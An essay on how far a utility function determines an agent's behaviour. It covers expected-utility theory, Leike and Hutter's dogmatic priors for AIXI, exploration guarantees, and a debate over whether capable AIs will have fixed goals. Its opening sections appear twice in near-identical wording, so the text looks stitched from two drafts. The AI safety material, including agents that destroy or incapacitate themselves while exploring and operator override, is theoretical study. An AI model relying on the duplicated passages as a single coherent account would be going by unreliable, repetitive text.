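# Utility Functions, Constraints and What Determines an Agent's Behaviour

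## What it would mean for a utility function to determine behaviour

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes an agent prefers. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. On the standard theory of rational choice, an agent does whatever it expects to score best. Knowing the function may still not be enough to predict what the agent will do, because its behaviour can also depend on its beliefs, its limited options and time to think, the rules it follows, the body or machine it runs on, and any task it is working on. How much of what an agent does comes from its utility function, and how much from these other things?

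The answer matters to several fields because they use utility functions for different purposes. Economists use them to describe how people choose and to advise on how people ought to choose. According to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, this double role sets economics apart from the natural sciences. Decision theorists care mostly about how people ought to choose. AI researchers use utility functions to infer what people want from their choices, and to reason about systems that nobody has built yet. For example, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes that an agent maximises expected utility but makes no assumption about what it ultimately wants.

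Each of these uses has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents it as standard thinking that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what she chooses, but adds that not everyone accepts this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the assumptions it calls "preferentist": that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents and AI systems should do so too, and that making an AI system safe means getting it to satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. It also argues that analysing an AI system as an expected-utility maximiser reveals only a little about how it will behave.

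Some of the disagreement arises because people are defending and attacking different claims. A forum post, *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, separates four, which need not be accepted together. One is that the first human-level AI will act as if it maximised a utility function, and a weaker one is that far more capable systems eventually will. The other two are that utility functions are a useful model of human preferences, and that each person's values would settle into a utility function after enough reflection.

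### From preferences to numbers

A preference is a comparison in which an agent ranks one option above another or is indifferent between them. Many economists equate preferring something with choosing it, or being disposed to choose it ("revealed preference"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. If preferences are just choices, a utility function built from them summarises behaviour and can hardly also explain it.

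What the function scores also matters. An outcome can be as narrow as a basket of goods or as wide as a history, the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Emily cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one and picks the red more or less arbitrarily. A little later she declines an offer of £1 to swap. If utility covers only mugs and money, no function fits her behaviour, since she was indifferent a moment ago and should now take the pound. If it also covers giving up something she already owns, a function fits easily. The textbook lets utility include whatever motivates an agent.

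A preference ranking determines only the order of the utilities. To make the distances between them meaningful, decision theorists use lotteries, in which each possible outcome has a known probability. For example, someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then offer her a lottery between the two and adjust the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and going to Bangkok for certain. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three-quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

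In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly when this kind of measurement works across the board. Their theorem puts four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
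- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both A and B, in the same proportion, does not change how she ranks them.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if she ranks all lotteries by their expected utility under a single utility function. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

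People do break the axioms, and not obviously through stupidity. In a draw from a hundred tickets, many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400 when every other ticket pays nothing. The second choice differs from the first only in that 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under both options now pay nothing, so holding both preferences violates Independence, and no utility function over the money prizes can represent them. The economist Maurice Allais published the puzzle in 1953, and decision theorists still disagree about whether people should change their preferences or theorists should give up the axiom.

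If an agent satisfies all four axioms, the theorem establishes that she behaves *as if* she were maximising the expectation of some function. That function is derived from her preferences, and the theorem does not show that she computes it or that anything in her head or circuitry corresponds to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports several philosophers making this point. A related difficulty is that the same agent can equally be represented as *failing* to maximise expected utility, with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Something besides her preferences therefore has to favour describing her as an expected utility maximiser.

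The theorem also takes its probabilities as given, as in a casino. Leonard Savage's later theorem (1954) derives both the probabilities and the utilities from an agent's preferences, but it assumes that she can rank every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including some that no action could bring about.

### One rule, four inputs

Put to work, the theory becomes a rule for choosing. Pick the feasible action *a* that maximises

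$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the outcomes, *P(o | a)* is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*, and *U(o)* is its utility. The rule needs four inputs: the utilities, the agent's beliefs (the probabilities), the set of feasible options, and a search that finds the maximum. It is easy to overlook the search, because it hides inside the word "maximises".

Suppose a commuter assigns a utility of 10 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving late. The train fare reduces her utility by 1, and the fare for a taxi, which is always punctual, reduces it by 4. If she believes the train is punctual with probability 0.9, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, against 10 − 4 = 6 for the taxi, so she takes the train. If she puts the probability at 0.5, the train's expected utility falls to 4 and she takes the taxi. The two options tie at 0.7. If she still puts the probability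 at 0.5 but has lost most of her money and can't afford a taxi, she takes the train.

She has changed her behaviour twice, but her utilities have stayed the same. A difference in her search for options could also have changed her behaviour. If it never occurs to her to call a taxi, she takes the train however late she expects it to be. The economist Herbert Simon allowed for this in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) by distinguishing the options open to an organism from the smaller set it considers.

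Across all such mornings, she has a policy, which is a complete rule for what to do in every situation she can meet. Her policy is roughly "taxi if I can afford it and the train's chance of being on time is below 0.7, otherwise train". Her utilities set the 0.7 threshold, but they don't determine whether the train's chance of being on time is above or below it on a given morning.

Lionel Levine (2026) makes a similar point with a delivery drone in *Math for AI Safety*. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. But even with a harmless goal, it will put the pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

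Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* describes why classical economists thought they could ignore the other inputs. They assumed that people have a fixed goal and always find the best means to it, so behaviour depends only on the goal and the environment. His example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements at known prices. Standard algorithms solve this problem, so anyone who wants the cheapest diet and reasons perfectly will reach the same answer, and one can ignore how they searched for it. He contrasted this with the travelling salesman's problem of finding the shortest route through many cities. A best route exists, but when there are many cities no computer could find it by checking every route, so what the salesman does depends on how he searches. I don't expect many real decisions to be like the diet problem, and Simon didn't either.

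## What it would mean for a utility function to determine behaviour

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes an agent prefers. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. On the standard theory of rational choice, an agent chooses the option it expects to score highest. Knowing the function is not enough to predict what the agent will do, because its behaviour also depends on its beliefs, the options it has, the time it has to think, the rules it follows, the body or machine it runs on and, usually, the task it is doing. How much of an agent's behaviour comes from its utility function, and how much from these other factors?

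The answer matters to several fields, which use utility functions for different purposes. Economists use them both to describe how people choose and to advise on how people ought to choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* says this double role sets economics apart from the natural sciences. Decision theorists care mostly about how people ought to choose. AI researchers use utility functions to infer people's preferences from their choices, and also to reason about systems that nobody has built yet. For example, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes an agent that maximises expected utility but leaves open what the agent ultimately wants.

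The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes as standard the view that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what she chooses, but adds that not everyone accepts it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises a set of assumptions it calls "preferentist": that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents and AI systems should do so too, and that making an AI system safe means getting it to satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. It argues, among other things, that analysing an AI system as an expected-utility maximiser reveals only a little about how it will behave.

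Some of the disagreement arises because people are defending and attacking different claims. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates four of them: that the first human-level AI will act as if it maximised a utility function, that far more capable systems will eventually do so, that utility functions are a useful model of human preferences, and that each person's values would settle into a utility function after enough reflection. One can accept some of these claims without accepting all four.

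### From preferences to numbers

An agent has a preference when it ranks one option above another. Many economists equate preferring something with choosing it, or being disposed to choose it ("revealed preference"). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. If preferences are just choices, a utility function built from them summarises behaviour and can hardly explain it.

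Whether a utility function fits an agent's behaviour also depends on what the function scores. An outcome can be as narrow as a basket of goods or as wide as a history, the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Emily cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one and picks the red more or less arbitrarily. Soon afterwards she declines an offer of £1 to swap. If utility covers only mugs and money, no function fits her behaviour, since she was indifferent between the mugs and should now take the pound. A function fits easily if utility also covers giving up something she already owns. The textbook lets utility include whatever motivates an agent.

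A ranking fixes only the order of the utilities. To get meaningful distances between them, decision theorists use lotteries, which give each of several outcomes with a known probability. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, and then find the lottery between those two that she likes exactly as much as a certain holiday in Bangkok. If that lottery gives her a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

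In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that settles when this kind of measurement works across the board. It puts four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
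- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both A and B, in the same proportion, does not change how she ranks them.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale.

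People do break the axioms, and not obviously through stupidity. In a draw from a hundred tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400 when all the other tickets pay nothing. The second pair of gambles is the first with the $2,400 prize removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, so this combination of preferences violates Independence, and no utility function over the money prizes can represent it. The economist Maurice Allais introduced the puzzle in the early 1950s, and decision theorists still disagree about whether to reject the preferences or the axiom.

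Even if an agent satisfies all four axioms, the theorem shows only that she behaves *as if* she were maximising the expectation of some function derived from her preferences. It does not follow that she computes this function, or that anything in her head or circuitry corresponds to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* credits several philosophers with this point. We can also represent the same agent equally well as someone who fails to maximise expected utility and whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, so we need a reason beyond her preferences to favour the expected-utility description.

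The theorem also takes probabilities as given, as they are in a casino. Leonard Savage's later theorem (1954) derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, but Savage had to assume that the agent can rank every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including some that no action could bring about.

### One rule, four inputs

Put to work, the theory becomes a rule for choosing. Pick the feasible action *a* that maximises

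$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

where *o* runs over the outcomes, *P(o | a)* is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*, and *U(o)* is its utility. The rule needs four inputs: the utilities, the agent's beliefs (the probabilities), the set of feasible options, and a search that finds the maximum. It is easy to overlook the search, because it hides inside the word "maximises".

Suppose a commuter assigns a utility of 10 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving late. Taking the train lowers her utility by 1, and taking a taxi, which is always punctual, lowers it by 4. If she believes the train is punctual with probability 0.9, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, against 10 − 4 = 6 for the taxi, so she takes the train. If she puts the probability at 0.5, the train's expected utility drops to 4 and she takes the taxi. The two options tie at 0.7. If her belief stays at 0.5 but she loses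 most of her money and can't pay for a taxi, she takes the train again.

Her behaviour has changed twice, but her utilities have not. A change in how she searches for options could have had the same effect. If it never occurs to her to call a taxi, she takes the train however late she expects it to be. The economist Herbert Simon allowed for this case in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) by distinguishing the options open to an organism from the smaller set it considers.

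She has a policy for all such mornings, a complete rule for what to do in every situation she can meet. It is roughly "taxi if I can afford it and the train's chance of being on time is below 0.7, otherwise train". Her utilities and the two fares set the 0.7 threshold, but they don't determine whether the train's chance of being on time is above or below it on a given morning. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) gives the example of a drone with the harmless goal of delivering a pizza, which will put the pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway as the address.

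Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, described how classical economists thought they could ignore the other inputs. They assumed that people have a given goal and always find the best means to it, so that, given the goal, the environment determines what they do. This works for his example of finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements at known prices, since standard algorithms solve that problem and everyone who reasons perfectly arrives at the same answer. It fails for a travelling salesman who wants the best route through many cities. A best route exists, but checking the alternatives one by one is infeasible unless the problem is small, so the route he takes depends on how he looks for it.

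If a constraint is anything that narrows or biases what an agent can or will do, then beliefs, options and search are all constraints. So are the rules an agent follows whatever the payoff, its physical organisation, the habits or training that give it a default way of acting, and its current task. An agent's constraint structure consists of all these constraints and the ways they depend on one another. For instance, the commuter can't afford the train, so her opinion of it makes no difference to whether she takes it. Some constraints are inside the agent. Simon pointed out that part of the "environment" may lie "within the skin" of the organism, as its top speed and its powers of calculation do. He also listed the agent's preferences among the givens. If preferences are counted this way, the utility function is one more constraint, and the dispute is about how much it contributes to determining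 behaviour.

### Record, predict, steer

"Determine" can mean at least three things here, and a utility function may manage one of them and fail at the others.

A function *records* behaviour if it fits what the agent has already done. This condition is easy to meet, because any behaviour fits some utility function. A month of train journeys fits the commuter's utilities given above, and it fits equally well those of a woman who simply loves trains.

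A utility function *predicts* behaviour if we can use it to work out what the agent will do in situations nobody has yet observed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a step towards this by measuring how closely a model based on a goal fits the agent's behaviour. For example, we suppose that a mouse wants the cheese, work out how it should then move, and measure how well this model predicts its actual movements. But a model that fits well in familiar surroundings may not fit in new ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) makes three assumptions that help the observer: the agent chooses what it believes is optimal, the observer can see the utilities it obtains, and the agent's beliefs about its actions are correct in the setting where the observer watches it.

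Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI choosing between two treatments. The AI knows that among ordinary patients the first treatment succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. It must then choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. On one model of how blood pressure and the disease interact, the success rates become 20 and 80 per cent, so the AI should choose the second treatment. On another they become 80 and 40 per cent, so it should choose the first. Both models fit everything the observer has seen, so even an observer who knows the AI's utilities cannot tell which model it has learned or predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues show that in other cases the data do rule out some actions, and occasionally all but one.

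A function *steers* behaviour if someone who alters it gets the change they expected. This is the sense that matters most to anyone who hopes to make an AI system safe by giving it the right goal. In an essay on what determines a mind's effects on the world, tsvibt (2023), a writer on AI alignment, set aside the answer "all of its parts and its surroundings" as true but useless, because it doesn't identify anything in particular that an outsider could act on. tsvibt also separates the kind of effects a mind has from their size. The kind is a matter of directionality, meaning which results the agent's activity tends towards, and a very powerful agent and a weak one could have the same directionality.

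In a follow-up, *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023), tsvibt says that an outsider would need something like a rudder to steer an agent. The utility function of an idealised, all-powerful agent is one, because replacing it makes the agent bring about a different world. The outsider must still be able to describe the desired world in the agent's own terms, which tsvibt calls a "big if". The function also works as a rudder only because the agent's model of the world and its search over plans turn the scores into action. Without these, it is "just an inscription on a box labeled 'utility function'". In tsvibt's view, humans have no such rudder, or not yet.

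The commuter example shows how much steering can depend on the other inputs. Suppose her employer wants her to take the taxi and can make punctuality worth more to her. If she thinks the train is on time nine days in ten, the employer has to raise the worth of punctuality from 10 to above 30 before she switches. If she thinks the train is on time only half the time, anything above 6 is enough, so she already takes the taxi. If she can't afford the taxi, she won't take it however much punctuality is worth to her.

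## What an ideal utility maximiser's goal leaves to its beliefs

The commuter's behaviour depended on her utilities, but also on her beliefs, her money and the options she thought of. An idealised agent could avoid most of these limits. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, considers every action open to it, plans as far ahead as its goal extends, and never miscalculates. If a utility function fully determines any agent's behaviour, it should determine AIXI's.

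No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, puts "Universal AI" at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence and describes it as well understood in theory.

### How AIXI works

At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It does not know in advance how its actions affect what it receives. Each hypothesis about this is a program, called an environment, that takes in the actions so far and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.

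AIXI starts with a prior over all the environments a computer could simulate. Simpler ones get more weight, and the measure of simplicity is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight. The agent's overall prediction is a weighted mixture,

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

where *a* stands for the actions up to step *t*, *e* for the observations and rewards, *ν* for an environment and *K(ν)* for the length of its shortest program.

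Evidence then shifts the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose one environment takes 10 bits and another 13, so the first starts out eight times as probable. If the first gives probability one half to what AIXI sees at each step and the second gives it probability one, they are equally probable after three steps. After ten, the second is 128 times as probable as the first.

Finally, AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward according to the updated mixture, assuming it will keep choosing the same way. Rewards in the distant future count for less, which keeps the total finite.

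The standard AIXI's utility is always the discounted sum of the rewards it receives from outside. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to other utility functions over whole histories, partly because people working on AI safety may want a goal that a user can specify separately from the rest of the agent. In both versions the search is perfect and the options are given, so only two of the four inputs to the rule for choosing can vary, the utilities and the beliefs.

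### A prior that dictates the policy

A program that takes one line in one language may take a page in another, so the prior depends on the choice of reference machine, the universal computer on which one measures program length.

The choice of machine matters little for pure prediction. Ray Solomonoff's method for predicting sequences, on which Hutter built AIXI, uses the same kind of prior, and changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

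For example, suppose AIXI has been following a policy that earns 0.2 a step, and deviating from it would in fact earn 1 a step for ever. But the prior gives probability 0.9 to an environment in which any deviation earns nothing from then on, and 0.1 to the true environment. The expected reward from deviating is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 a step, which is less than 0.2, so AIXI stays with the policy.

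AIXI learns nothing about deviating by staying. The two environments make the same predictions for an agent that never deviates, so each new observation multiplies both weights by the same factor and the 0.9 stays at 0.9. AIXI's calculation therefore gives the same answer even after a million steps.

The agent avoids deviating largely because the punishment is permanent, so a single mistake would lose it too much. If a wrong deviation lost it only one step's reward, a patient agent would try it. For example, if each step counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, trying once would be worth about 0.28 a step on average, because the agent has a 0.1 chance of finding a lasting reward of 1 and otherwise loses almost nothing.

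Leike and Hutter proved the general version. For any policy that a computer could carry out, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates, a state they call "hell". They then mix this environment with the ordinary mixture, giving it a share of 1/(1 + *ε*), where *ε* is any small number they choose. Deviating is now worth at most *ε*/(1 + *ε*), since rewards never exceed 1. The value of following the policy is unchanged, so AIXI follows it as long as it expects more than *ε* from doing so. With *ε* at 0.1, the hell environment has a share of about 0.91, and AIXI follows the chosen policy as long as its expected reward is above 0.1.

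They call this a dogmatic prior. It meets every formal requirement for a simplicity prior, because some universal machine has short programs for exactly these environments. In one of their examples, a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit and 0 otherwise. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI get only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

A second construction removes the influence of the rewards. Suppose AIXI cares only about its first *m* steps. Leike and Hutter describe a machine on which every program begins with *m* bits that scramble the agent's first *m* actions. All scramblings are equally likely, so AIXI expects the same rewards whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a version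 of AIXI with limited computing time from acting at all.

These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate a trusted machine, and be imitated by it, using short translation programs. With *ε* at 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs at most four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The program for the other direction has to spell out the favoured policy, so it is long for elaborate dogmas but short enough to allow simple ones such as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter point out that the proposal only moves the problem to the choice of the trusted machine.

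The goal of maximising reward is compatible with almost any behaviour that earns a little reward, even if the agent reasons perfectly. To predict what AIXI will do, one also needs to know its prior. I find this the clearest result in the subject, because neither weakness of will nor a lack of computing power can explain the behaviour.

### What it takes to correct a bad prior

Evidence corrects a bad prior in prediction, because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. It may not do so for an agent, which sees only the results of the actions it takes. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, traced the difficulty of proving AIXI optimal to this difference, and proved that AIXI can be suboptimal. In the long run AIXI learns the value of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn the value of the alternatives.

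Leike and Hutter note that ordinary Bayesian agents still end up acting optimally in one well-known class of environments, provided they look further and further ahead as time passes. In these environments, the agent can reach every state from every other, and the state it observes contains all the information relevant to what comes next, so no mistake is permanent. The hell environment violates the first condition.

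Elsewhere, somebody has to make the agent explore more than its own expected reward would justify. One way is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were the true one for a stretch of time, and then picks again. In the toy case it picks the true environment with probability 0.1 in each stretch, so it has an 88 per cent chance of deviating within twenty stretches. It then receives a reward of 1, which eliminates the dogma because that reward is impossible in the hell environment.

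*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between a Thompson sampling agent and the best possible policy shrinks to zero, provided that the true environment is among the countably many the agent considers and the agent initially gives it a probability above zero.

A stronger guarantee is that the gap closes with probability 1 in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can offer this. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that can, called Inq. It explores at random, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. The proof needs a nonzero prior on the truth, a limited total amount to learn, and an agent that does not plan ever further ahead. *A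 Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that an agent can get arbitrarily close to optimal without modelling its environment. The agent predicts the rewards that follow each action and sometimes acts at random. This result also requires the agent's initial hypotheses to include the true pattern of rewards, which depends partly on the agent's own behaviour.

These proofs establish less than they seem to, because they compare the agent with the best anyone could do from the agent's current situation. If hell is real in the toy case, the Thompson sampler will eventually deviate and fall into it. It will then count as optimal, since no policy earns anything there. For the same reason, Leike and colleagues can limit the total reward lost only by assuming that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes.

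In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that explores enough to satisfy the stronger guarantee. They prove that if the agent cannot find a way to get nearly perfect rewards for ever, then for any given event it will, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose the ability to do so. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They also propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, and prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less.

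A human could also help earlier. One commenter in *versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a forum discussion of the dogmatic prior, suggests a long learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try things. In the toy case, a single forced deviation would be enough, provided the operator knew it was safe.

All of these remedies leave the goal unchanged. Besides adding evidence, they change how the agent chooses or let someone else choose for it. The dogmatic AIXI makes no error by its own standards, because exploring has lower expected utility than not exploring, given its beliefs.

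### Direction or competence

Leike and Hutter present their result partly as one about competence, in which AIXI with a bad prior still pursues reward but is bad at getting it. They score agents by the reward they would earn across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity on a given machine, and show that AIXI with a dogmatic prior from another machine can score close to the lowest possible value.

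But the favoured policy can be any computable policy that brings in enough reward, including one that performs an elaborate task well. If the policy builds bridges, and the prior is one on which stopping leads to hell, an observer would see AIXI's activity tend reliably towards building bridges. The prior has changed the agent's directionality, although the utility function has stayed the same.

The two descriptions differ in what they imply about how to change the agent. An agent that valued bridges for their own sake would keep building them after learning that it could safely stop. The dogmatic AIXI would stop as soon as it expected more reward from something else. It would also give up the policy if the reward it expected from following it fell below the reward it expects from deviating (0.1 in the toy case). Raising the true reward for deviating would have no effect, because AIXI would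 never find out. I think the prior changes what the agent does until somebody corrects that prior, and the utility function determines what happens afterwards. Without outside correction, the difference between the two descriptions may never show in the agent's behaviour.

It is sometimes hard to tell an agent's beliefs from its goal. Some of the programs in AIXI's prior stop producing output, and no algorithm can exclude them all. This can be read as a chance that the agent dies and gets zero reward afterwards, or as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before that reward arrives. If the agent gets zero reward after an ending and each step counts half as much as the last, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky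 one is worth 2/3.

If we now subtract 3 from both rewards, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent prefers to risk death. This happens because the subtraction lowers the reward for every step the agent lives through but leaves death at zero, so it does more than move the zero point. Whether the agent becomes suicidal depends on whether it believes that receiving no further input means death, which the list of rewards does not specify.

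### The goal and what carries it out

tsvibt, whose real name is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, calls the rudder of a mind its telopheme. His essay is mainly about the telophore, which is whatever makes the rudder work. The telotect is whatever produced the other two, such as evolution or training.

He wants the telophore to be the smallest set of elements that is enough to explain how the goal works. He rejects the obvious candidate, the whole rest of the agent, as too broad, because we would then have to understand everything to understand how the goal works. For instance, we do not need to know everything an agent believes about the world if we know that it correctly predicts the consequences of its possible policies. He compares this to a theorem prover, where we can be sure that the conclusions will follow from the axioms without knowing what the conclusions will be.

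This would help anyone who wants to predict or steer an agent from its goal, since they could rely on a few general facts about the agent instead of knowing most of its contents. The telophore can also be larger than one might expect, because if a person can modify a powerful mind at will, any explanation of how the mind's goal survives to take effect has to include that person.

tsvibt says that if an agent updates by Bayes' rule over a sufficiently general set of hypotheses, we can tell that it will come to correct beliefs about things that give off evidence. The dogmatic AIXI updates this way, but an action it never takes gives off no evidence, so it never learns what would happen under policies it doesn't follow. To rely on a general fact about an agent's beliefs instead of knowing the contents of its world model, we would also need to know that its prior is not dogmatic, or that it explores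 enough. I think tsvibt's argument survives with this addition.

He also raised a deeper doubt himself. The original essay compared a telophore without a telopheme to a person's drive to protect their children before they have any. In a later edit he called this a strange way to put it, because such a drive is already a kind of preference about which preferences to acquire.

In another edit, he considered an agent that discovers the world is not made of the things it thought it was, and has to work out what its old goal means in the new terms. Its preferences about how to do this seem to belong to the goal. But doing it may use the whole mind, and in that case, he wrote, "the telopheme idea is just confused". In reply to a comment, he said that the concepts as he had laid them out "don't really work", since people also value certain processes and certain properties of their own minds.

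In the same discussion, he gave the example of someone picking blueberries. To like blueberries, she has to know what they are, and she knows this through eyes and hands practised at finding and picking them. Other hands might have done as well, but she needs some way of finding and picking blueberries, and her liking can't be separated from that knowledge and skill. AIXI avoids this problem because its designer decided in advance that its goal would be to maximise a number arriving through one channel.

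### Must a capable agent have a fixed goal?

If goals and the rest of the mind are hard to separate in people, perhaps they will be in advanced AI as well. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) asked why so many writers on AI safety assume otherwise. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI about as broadly capable as a person.) These writers picture a single goal with a planner wrapped around it. The planner decides which of the agent's abilities to use, and nothing the agent learns can change the goal. He soon named such agents "wrapper-minds" in a follow-up, *wrapper-minds are the enemy*.

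He grants that someone who already has a fixed goal has reason to protect it, but he doubts that this structure would arise in the first place. An agent's success depends mostly on its abilities in any case, since "maximise paperclips" contains no advice on how to win at chess. People can plan across many areas of life, and they gained enormous power over other apes without such a wrapper. Their goals change, and they often welcome the change. An AI like that might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion, whereas he thinks one with a wrapper would inevitably be hard to make safe.

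Rob Bensinger replied that goals may start out unstable and become stable, because an agent that keeps pursuing one thing gets more done. He compared an agent with changing goals to Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. The woman and the werewolf want different things and keep undoing each other's work, so both can see the advantage of a stable goal without already having one. Once she is capable enough, the woman will try to cure herself or chain up the werewolf, or the two will agree on a compromise and turn themselves into an agent that pursues it.

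The argument is good when the conflict is sharp and the agent can rewrite itself, but weaker for someone whose interests shift gradually and who doesn't mind. Quintin Pope thought that learning systems would be more like the second case, with a range of values that depend on the situation and change with experience. His example is a person with ordinary moral habits who has to choose a charity and finds that her habits don't help. She considers utilitarianism, notices that following it would also mean overriding judgments she was already confident in, and so limits or amends it. Her old values influence which new one she adopts, and she ends up using both to make decisions.

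Others thought that the question matters less than it seems. TekhneMakre argued that a mind whose aims keep shifting would still pursue things that are useful for almost any aim, and that an agent can have large effects only if its actions combine towards some result. If that is right, an agent without a fixed goal could still be dangerous. Jacob Pfau found it coherent to expect that the first AI systems to transform the world would have no single final goal, but that sufficiently advanced ones would. A later reviewer of nostalgebraist's question disagreed even about the advanced systems, believing that any pull towards a fixed outer goal is tiny compared with the influence of training data and of the goals that people deliberately train in.

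A wrapper is also hard to build in practice, because its utility function has to score every future that the planner can imagine. Take a machine meant to maximise the number of paperclips. If the function scores what the machine's cameras show, a paperclip stops counting when it leaves the cameras' view. If it scores the machine's internal model of the world, the programmer has to know how that model will represent paperclips, even after the machine has learned better representations. The likely solution is to have the machine learn its utility function from examples, and then experience can change the function. The resulting agent could still pursue something bizarre with perfect consistency, because a learned function can give wrong scores in unfamiliar situations, and a planner that searches hard for high scores will tend to find those errors.

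I don't think anyone in this exchange showed that capable agents must have fixed goals, or that they won't have them. Bensinger's argument is a reason to expect some pressure towards stable goals, but it doesn't show how strong that pressure is compared with everything else that shapes an agent during training.

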